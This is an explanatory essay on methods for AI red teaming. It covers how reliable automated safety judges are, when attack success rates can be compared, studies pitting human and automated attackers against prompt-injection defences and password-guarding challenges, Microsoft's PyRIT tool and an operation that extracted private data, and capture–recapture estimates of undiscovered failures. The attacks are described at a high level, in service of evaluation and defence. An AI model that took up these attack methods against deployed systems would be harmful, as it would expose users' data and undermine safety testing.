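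The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, collected about 23,000 replies, and had Grok 4.1 regrade them using a general rubric. Grok's grades differed from those of Garak's evaluators on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. The rate of disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 regrade the replies in those 22 categories. It went through several checks before each verdict and did not see the earlier verdicts. Grok agreed with it 89% of the time, and Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time.

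These figures measure agreement with another model, although the paper calls them accuracy. To check that model, the first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with it on 93% of them (kappa 0.85). If the model's true rate of disagreement with people is 7%, Grok agrees with people on between 82% and 96% of replies, and Garak's evaluators on between 65% and 79%. Grok would still be the better choice on average, although the 7% is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one labeller and 200 replies.

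Garak's evaluators did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories. Replacing 17 of the evaluators gave slightly higher agreement than replacing them all (89.9% against 89.3%). In the Topic category, no judge agreed with the verifier on more than 63% of replies. The researchers suggest that such low agreement can mean the definition of success is ambiguous, in which case a better judge won't help until someone rewrites the definition.

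Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. They calculated this range from the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. This is a worst case, because disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two quantities must be worth comparing even if the team could measure them perfectly. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates must measure those quantities.

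Their analogy is a medical trial. A doctor would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. In red teaming, the equivalent of the survival period includes the definition of success, the mix of requests, the attacker's resources and how the team combines repeated attempts.

Success rates over many attempts can differ even when the average rate per attempt is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's output and found that, at most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the output became more random, because the successes were spread over more requests. For example, if two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, repeated attempts will still succeed on only 20% of requests. If each of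 the ten succeeds a fifth of the time, 49 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success on every request.

The second condition can fail even if the team uses the same judge throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues collected examples from earlier research. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another team's judge flagged replies that contained only a marker for unknown or finished text. Some attacks make a target produce confused or invented answers, which judges may count as successes. In each case, one target or attack could look more dangerous only because the judge misjudged its replies.

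The wording experiment by Feffer and colleagues has this weakness too, because a single judge graded all the replies. If one set of instructions produced replies that were easier to misjudge, the resulting difference could look like an effect of the wording.

A valid comparison may still tell a team little if it uses the wrong attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result should change someone's mind about whether a system is safe. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the attack still worked on 90% of unsafe systems but also on 85% of safe ones, a failure would lower those odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1).

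None of this applies to a red team that only wants to find failures. If the supermarket's assistant suggests hummus for a child with a sesame allergy and a dietitian confirms the mistake, the supermarket can fix it without knowing the judge's error rates. But those rates matter when the supermarket wants to claim that the new assistant makes fewer such mistakes than the old one.

### Why the checks disagree

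The HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's study and roughly half the time in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The way the researchers chose the replies, rather than the new models and attacks, could explain much of the difference.

Suppose the supermarket has 1,000 replies, of which 900 are obviously fine and the judge passes them all. The other 100 are difficult, half of them are violations, and the judge does no better than guessing. Its measured accuracy is 95% if the dietitians label every reply, but 50% if they label only the difficult ones. Both figures are correct, but the 95% figure doesn't show that the judge misses half the violations.

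Screening with StrongREJECT had a similar effect. The harmless replies left in the sample were ones StrongREJECT had already misclassified as harmful, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. The audit therefore doesn't show that judges perform at chance across all the replies from an attack. It also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it rated harmless. But the flagged replies matter most for a reported success rate, because false alarms are counted as successes along with real violations.

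Screening may not explain everything. When half the replies in a sample are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. So if the classifier was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, its sensitivity was at most 90%, even if it wrongly flagged every harmless reply. Gao measured a sensitivity of 97%. That gap could be partly chance, though, because there were so few replies for each combination of model and attack.

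| Study | Which replies people labelled | Human standard | What was new to the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | 200 from each of two datasets | Majority of three experts, using the judge's own guidelines | Attack | F1 of 0.83 and 0.75 |
| *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* | 100 random replies from each of nine models | Human labels for hate speech | Replies from a new round of generation | 87.6% agreement, against 86.4% before |
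| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | The tool's developers | Transcripts, after tuning on others | Rank correlation of 0.86 |
| Gao | 596 from the classifier's validation set | Majority of three people | Little for the classifier | 90% accuracy |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 that another judge had flagged | Usually one person, grading willingness to comply | Targets and attacks | About 57% accuracy on a balanced sample |
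| Erez and colleagues | 200 random replies | First author | Not a test of shift | 93% agreement for the verifier |

The two studies also used different human standards. Diao and colleagues' experts followed Llama Guard's own guidelines, which gave Llama Guard 2 an advantage. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a scale that the judges' developers had not written, so some of the judges' mistakes could reflect different definitions of harm. But the scale counted even partial compliance as harmful, so a narrower human definition is unlikely to be the main reason for so many false alarms.

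The degree of shift is the hardest factor to isolate. The favourable studies mostly changed one thing, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* differed from the classifier's original validation in its targets, attacks, selection of replies and human standard. It shows that good results on a validation set can be a poor guide to a judge's performance on flagged replies from an attack, but it can't show how much of the loss came from each change.

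Newer judges may still miss harmful replies that another judge confidently passed. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes ten replies that a safety judge had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on replies the first judge was unsure about, catching eight of the nine harmful ones. It wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless replies in that group, compared with 58% for GPT-4o mini.

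Ten replies are too few to estimate how often the newest models miss harm, and another judge had already got these ones wrong. The labels may also be partly at fault, since when the two human graders disagreed, the final label usually followed one designated annotator. If several very different models pass a reply that a person called harmful, the team should reread both the reply and the rubric before deciding whether the label or the models are wrong.

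### A fair test of transfer

For a fair test, the supermarket would have to freeze the judge before anyone looked at the new replies. Dietitians would then grade a random sample from each assistant blind, using the same rubric as before.

They should also regrade some of last year's replies, mixed in with the new ones. If the dietitians have become stricter, the judge will seem less accurate even though it hasn't changed, and comparing their old and new grades would show this. Regrading would also show how often the dietitians agree with each other on both sets, which matters because the new replies may be harder for everyone to grade.

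The supermarket should also test combinations of changes by trying the old and new attacks on both the old and new assistants. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the same attack could be hard to judge on one target and easier on another, so tests that change only the assistant or only the attack might not predict what happens when both are new.

The supermarket should report sensitivity and specificity as separate figures for each of the four combinations. It should also compare each assistant's violation rate from the judge with its rate from the dietitians, since it will use the judge to compare assistants.

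The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 85% to 75%, the supermarket needs about 250 acceptable replies from each assistant. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 violations from each. If a fifth of the replies are violations, the supermarket has to label about 1,000 random replies per assistant to find that many. Doing this separately for each attack doubles the work.

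Labelling more of the flagged replies would reduce the total, as long as the supermarket weights them properly and still labels enough of the replies the judge passed. The supermarket could also secretly instruct an assistant to suggest dishes with sesame, an idea borrowed from Bloom's test. This would easily produce many violations, but they might be more obvious than the assistant's natural mistakes. The test could therefore reveal a bad judge, but catching these violations wouldn't prove that a judge is good.

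A smaller test can still be worthwhile, because a fall in specificity from 85% to 50% would be hard to miss with 50 acceptable replies. But if the judge does well on those 50, the supermarket has only ruled out a large fall. It would still need fresh labels before claiming that one assistant is a few points safer than another.

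## Whether automated probing finds what human experts find

Even a judge whose grades matched the dietitians' on every reply could grade only the replies it received. By Kaur's reasoning, if none of the attacker model's prompts involve a baby, finding no failures is no evidence about whether the assistant gives unsafe advice on honey for babies, because the result would be the same either way.

More probes help only with failures that the probes can reach, and rare failures take a great many probes to find. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. To learn whether automated probing finds what human experts find, evaluators have to test the same system with both and compare the failures each one finds.

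### What a fair comparison needs

Human experts and automated probes should test the same frozen version of the assistant. They also need the same rules, including what counts as a violation, which scenarios they start from and whether they can see the assistant's hidden instructions.

The budget is harder to equalise. At STAR's pace of just under 12 minutes per conversation, the dietitians could hold about 500 conversations in 100 hours, while an attacker model could easily hold 50,000. Limiting each side to 500 conversations would remove automation's main advantage, but giving each side a week would leave out the time people spend setting up the attacker and checking what it finds.

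The supermarket could instead give each side 100 hours of staff time and the same computing budget. If setting up the attacker takes 20 hours and checking a flagged reply takes three minutes, the remaining 80 hours are enough to check 1,600 replies. The supermarket should also record when each side finds each failure, because one side may be ahead after a day and behind after a week.

Next, someone has to sort the findings into types, since the attacker may return 300 versions of the hummus problem. The sorters shouldn't know who found what, or they might split the dietitians' findings into many types and group the attacker's into only a few. Rewriting every finding as a one-line description in the same format would hide most of the clues to its source.

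They also need a rule for deciding whether failures involving hummus and halva are one type or two. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't have dealt with it, which suits this purpose. If a list of dishes containing sesame would prevent both failures, they are one type.

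Finally, the supermarket needs a second team of dietitians, working separately. Suppose automation finds 12 of the first team's 40 failure types. If the second team also finds only 12 of them, the attacker model reproduces the first team's list as well as another group of experts does.

### What the published comparisons measured

No published comparison found so far meets all these conditions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists a comparison of human and AI red teamers under a fixed budget as future work. Two large studies from 2025 come closest, but their results suggest opposite answers.

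*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used automated and human attackers to test defences meant to protect AI agents from prompt injection. The automated attacker ran an evolutionary search. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attempts based on earlier ones and the target's responses, and another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The human attackers were entrants in an online competition with cash prizes.

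In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a site run by their company, Dreadnode. Crucible's users try to break language models in set challenges, such as extracting a secret. Most type their messages by hand, but some write scripts.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 29 scenarios shared by both sides | 30 challenges |
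| People | Over 500 contestants, most of whom skipped some scenarios | 1,674 users, mostly working by hand |
| Automation | One search per scenario, up to 800 queries | Users' scripts, with or without manual work |
| Human success | 100% as a group; 75% for the best individual who tried every scenario | 47.6% |
| Automated success | 69% | 69.5% |
| Effort | $14,600 for the top seven contestants, plus $200 prizes for individual challenges | Median solving time of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation |
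| Overlap | People succeeded wherever the search did | Each challenge had a set goal |

Nasr and colleagues counted the contestants as successful on a scenario if any one of them succeeded. This gave people many independent tries at each scenario, while the search had a single run, and its results varied a lot between runs. The search looks better when compared with individual contestants. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them and trailed the third by about two scenarios. Even this comparison is rough, because contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

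The 69% could also be out of date. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target and found that more capable models were better attackers. A current model might therefore do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did against the same defences.

On Crucible, automated sessions had a higher success rate than manual ones in 25 of the 30 challenges, so automation's lead doesn't just reflect which challenges the script-writers chose. But people who can write such scripts are probably more skilled, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones.

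Mulla and colleagues had to work out afterwards which sessions were automated, partly from the number and timing of the messages. They admit they probably counted some manual sessions as automated. A very persistent person, who is more likely to succeed anyway, could easily be counted as automated.

More than half of the "automated" cases mixed scripts with manual work. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for scripts alone, which fits poorly with the paper's advice to combine human creativity with automation. Perhaps people tried a second method mainly when the first had failed.

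The solving times are also hard to interpret. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, few users will write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in a minute. They also describe manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, although the ratio between their two medians is nearly eight.

A more basic limitation is that both studies gave the attackers their goals. In the supermarket example, this would be like telling every attacker to make the assistant suggest hummus to someone with a sesame allergy. The results would show who could do it, but not who would have thought of testing sesame. Nasr and colleagues did look briefly at the methods the search used, and noticed no completely new strategy.

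An automated attacker can succeed often while searching narrowly. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of ordinary computer security, Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of runs. It never reused a stolen login, so it could miss attacks that carry information from one service to another. Running it 100 times would give a precise success rate, but the model could still miss those attacks.

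### How developers combine people and automation

Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, fully manual testing had become impractical because there were so many products and each could do so many things. Two of their eight lessons are that automation can help cover more of the risks and that the human element of red teaming is crucial.

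The team's own tool, PyRIT, began as a set of one-off scripts. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes its six components. Datasets supply prompts and templates, and converters translate, rephrase or otherwise change them. Targets connect PyRIT to the system under test, scorers grade the replies, and memory keeps every exchange. An orchestrator runs the process, often with an attacker model that writes each message based on the last reply.

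With PyRIT, the human red teamer chooses the target, the objective and the scoring method. A dietitian could write an objective about sesame and a rule for grading the responses, and PyRIT could then try that objective in a dozen languages overnight. It would not identify objectives she had missed, such as one about honey.

As a demonstration, Lopez Munoz and colleagues had GPT-4o play a game in which a chatbot guards a password, and GPT-4o obtained the password on the first four of ten levels. But the objective they print for the first level suggests a particular approach in some detail, so the person who wrote it deserves part of the credit.

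Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe an operation that depended on understanding how a whole product fits together. Red teamers discovered some of the system's internal functions, got the system to write a program that used them, and ran the program to extract private data. They wrote the prompts by hand. The case shows the value of a person who understands the system, but it can't show whether an attacker model would have found the same route.

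Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a more automated arrangement. A population of attacker models tries to draw out replies that break a policy or are unhelpful, several judge models score the replies, and the attackers use those scores to improve. Policy experts still influence the search by contributing to the rules that the judges apply. The attackers can generate examples very quickly, but they learn only from failures the judges detect.

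People can also explore first and turn what they find into tests that a machine can repeat. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. The repeated tests work well for checking that an old failure hasn't returned, but they won't cover anything the people missed.

Some red teamers have much less faith in their tools. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China. Of the 15 in the main round, 11 had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on it. They said current tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not fit their needs. One used ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many variants, which let a small team test at a larger scale.

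The study's argument that experts must supply the first examples in a new domain is sensible, but it comes from one university researcher, not the whole group. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red teaming experience, so their views are better evidence of how the tools fit into daily work than of what automation can do.

Other interviews show that people inside an organisation have blind spots too. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the failures they would expect from that training. Another had worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. He saw nothing wrong with the psychological questionnaires themselves, but said users often found them confusing or unsatisfactory when an AI sent them. The supermarket's human team should therefore include a parent or two as well as dietitians, or the comparison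 will overstate how complete the experts' list is.

### Steering the attacker model towards expert practice

Suppose the supermarket's experts have found 40 types of failure. The supermarket can use 20 to improve the attacker model and keep the other 20 hidden from it. If the attacker finds five of the hidden types before the update and nine after it, on the same budget, it may have learned something that helps it find types of failure it wasn't shown. With only 20 hidden types, the gain could also be luck, so the supermarket should repeat the test with several different splits.

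The simplest change is to start the attacker from cases that experts wrote. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gives some idea of what human material can add, although it tested attack methods rather than subject expertise. The system succeeded 75% of the time using only methods devised by people, and 78% using only methods its own agent proposed. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the paper's results table, but 86% according to the paper's text.

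Adding the human methods raised success by 4 to 8 points. Success can rise without coverage improving, so the supermarket should judge its expert cases by the number of hidden types found.

A finished case leaves out how the expert arrived at it. When the assistant recommends a stir-fry, a dietitian might wonder about the marinade and ask what is in the sauce. An attacker model could learn this habit of following up on replies from full transcripts, used as examples in its prompt or for further training. The hidden failures should come from dietitians whose transcripts the model hasn't seen. Otherwise, the supermarket can't distinguish a general skill from one dietitian's favourite questions. It should also check whether the attacker follows up on the reply or merely copies the dietitian's way of writing.

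Developers can also reward variety. Nasr and colleagues' search does this by sorting attempts by length and diversity and keeping the best in each group. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for red teaming AI agents, measures variety among confirmed failures instead. It classifies each by its consequence, the attack method and where the attack entered. One of its measures is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen failures belong to different categories:

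diversity = 1 − Σ (share of failures in each category)²

The index is 0.27 if 85 of the attacker's 100 confirmed failures concern sesame and three other allergens account for five each, and 0.75 if each of the four allergens accounts for 25. ASPIRE also uses a normalised entropy score, which penalises an attacker more heavily for missing rare categories.

Neither score gives credit for a failure outside the categories. An attacker could spread its attempts evenly across four allergens and never try a case involving a baby. If the supermarket rewards the attacker for a high diversity score, it should judge the results by a different measure, such as the number of distinct failure types that people confirm per 100 hours.

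Experts can also teach the attacker which failures matter. The dietitians could compare pairs of failures and judge separately which is more dangerous and which a customer is more likely to meet. A suggestion that would harm someone with nine allergies may be very dangerous but rarely come up. A scoring model trained on these choices could then guide the attacker's search.

To check this, other dietitians should rank new finds without seeing the model's scores. The supermarket can then count how often the two rankings agree, and how many of the attacker's top 20 finds the dietitians would want fixed first. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports severity and five other measures, including the number of unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time and whether each can be triggered again. Using several measures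 makes it harder for an attacker to score well by producing many trivial failures.

The comparison with experts also produces a list of failures that only people found, which the supermarket can add to the attacker's starting cases. If it adds the honey recipe, the attacker will almost certainly find that recipe next time. A more useful test is whether the attacker also finds a related failure that isn't in the starting cases, such as recommending unpasteurised cheese to a pregnant customer.

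The supermarket should then repeat the comparison with new experts. If the attacker missed 28 of the experts' 40 failure types the first time and misses 20 of 40 the second time, the feedback may have helped, or the developers may have fixed the failures that the attacker used to miss. Running the old attacker on the new assistant would help separate the two explanations.

### Estimating what both sides missed

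Suppose people find 40 types of failure, automation finds 60, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 88 distinct types. We can also use the overlap to estimate how many types neither has found.

Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch another batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. Here, people had already found 12 of automation's 60 failure types, or a fifth, so their 40 may be about a fifth of the total, which suggests 200. The Chapman formula corrects a bias in small samples:

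estimated total = (40 + 1) × (60 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

That would leave about 103 types that neither side has found. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a study of an unrelated subject, gives the usual formula for the variance, where a and b are the two counts and m is the overlap:

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

For the supermarket, this gives a standard error of about 38 and a 95% interval from 118 to 265. In practice the interval is too narrow, because it assumes that finding a failure in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other.

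Some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose the assistant has 16 types of failure that are easy to find and 448 that are hard. People and automation each find 12 of the easy types, with nine in common. Of the hard types, people find 28 and automation finds 48, with three in common. The totals are again 40 for people, 60 for automation and 12 for both, so the formula still gives 191, although the assistant has 464 types of failure. People and automation both tend to find the easy failures, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is.

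The opposite happens if people and automation look in different places. Suppose there are 30 failures in an area both search, 30 in an area only people search and 50 in an area only automation searches. In the shared area, people find 18 and automation finds 20, with 12 found by both. People find another 22 in their own area, and automation finds another 40 in its own. The three counts are the same as before, but the true total is only 110.

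If lists of 40 and 60 did not overlap, the estimate would be 2,500. *Context Engineering* (2026), which traces the method's use in software inspection, applies it to a case where an auditor found 12 problems and the builder found none of them. The formula gives a total of 12, which would mean the auditor had found every problem. The paper rightly notes that this estimate is extremely uncertain.

A benchmark of software bugs shows how serious the first problem can be. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), six AI systems looked for 132 known vulnerabilities and together found 63, including 43 that more than one system found. The published counts imply that each system found about 28 on average, and that each pair had about 14 in common. Putting those averages into the Chapman formula gives an estimated total of about 55, which is less than half the true number and fewer than the six systems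 found.

The benchmark compared AI systems with each other, and their blind spots might be more alike than those of a person and a machine. But an attacker model that has learned from expert transcripts may start to share the experts' blind spots. The overlap would then rise and the estimate would fall, even if nobody had searched any more of the assistant's possible failures.

The estimate also depends on how the sorters group the finds. With broader types, the same lists might shrink to 25 and 30, with 15 in common, for an estimated total of 49. With narrower types, they might grow to 50 and 80, with eight in common, for an estimated total of 458. The supermarket should fix the grouping rule before anyone sees the overlap, and publish all three counts with the estimate. *What Prediction Markets Can See* treats its own result as a diagnostic rather than a population count, which would be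 wise here too.

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI red teaming. The nearest work, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), adapts a related method, Good–Turing estimation, to coverage gaps in deployed machine learning systems. In its basic form, the method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 conversations contain 20 failure types that appeared only once, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is about 2%.

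Li and colleagues adapted it to decide when to stop testing. Their method calculates an upper limit on that chance after every session, and the guarantee still holds if the team keeps checking and stops as soon as the limit is low enough. They tried it on records of coding agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 categories. Bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions.

Li and colleagues also tested a version in which a cheap automated labeller does most of the grading and a more reliable one checks a sample. This version used fewer reliable labels (896) but more sessions (8,943). The reliable labels came from another model, so these trials show the method's statistical behaviour but not how well it matches human judgement.

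The method works only if the test sessions resemble real use or have a known relationship to it. The supermarket could apply it to a random sample of ordinary customer conversations, but not directly to red teaming, because nobody knows how much more often a dietitian asks about babies than a customer does. Even with ordinary conversations, a 10% limit does not rule out a honey recipe that turns up once in 10,000.
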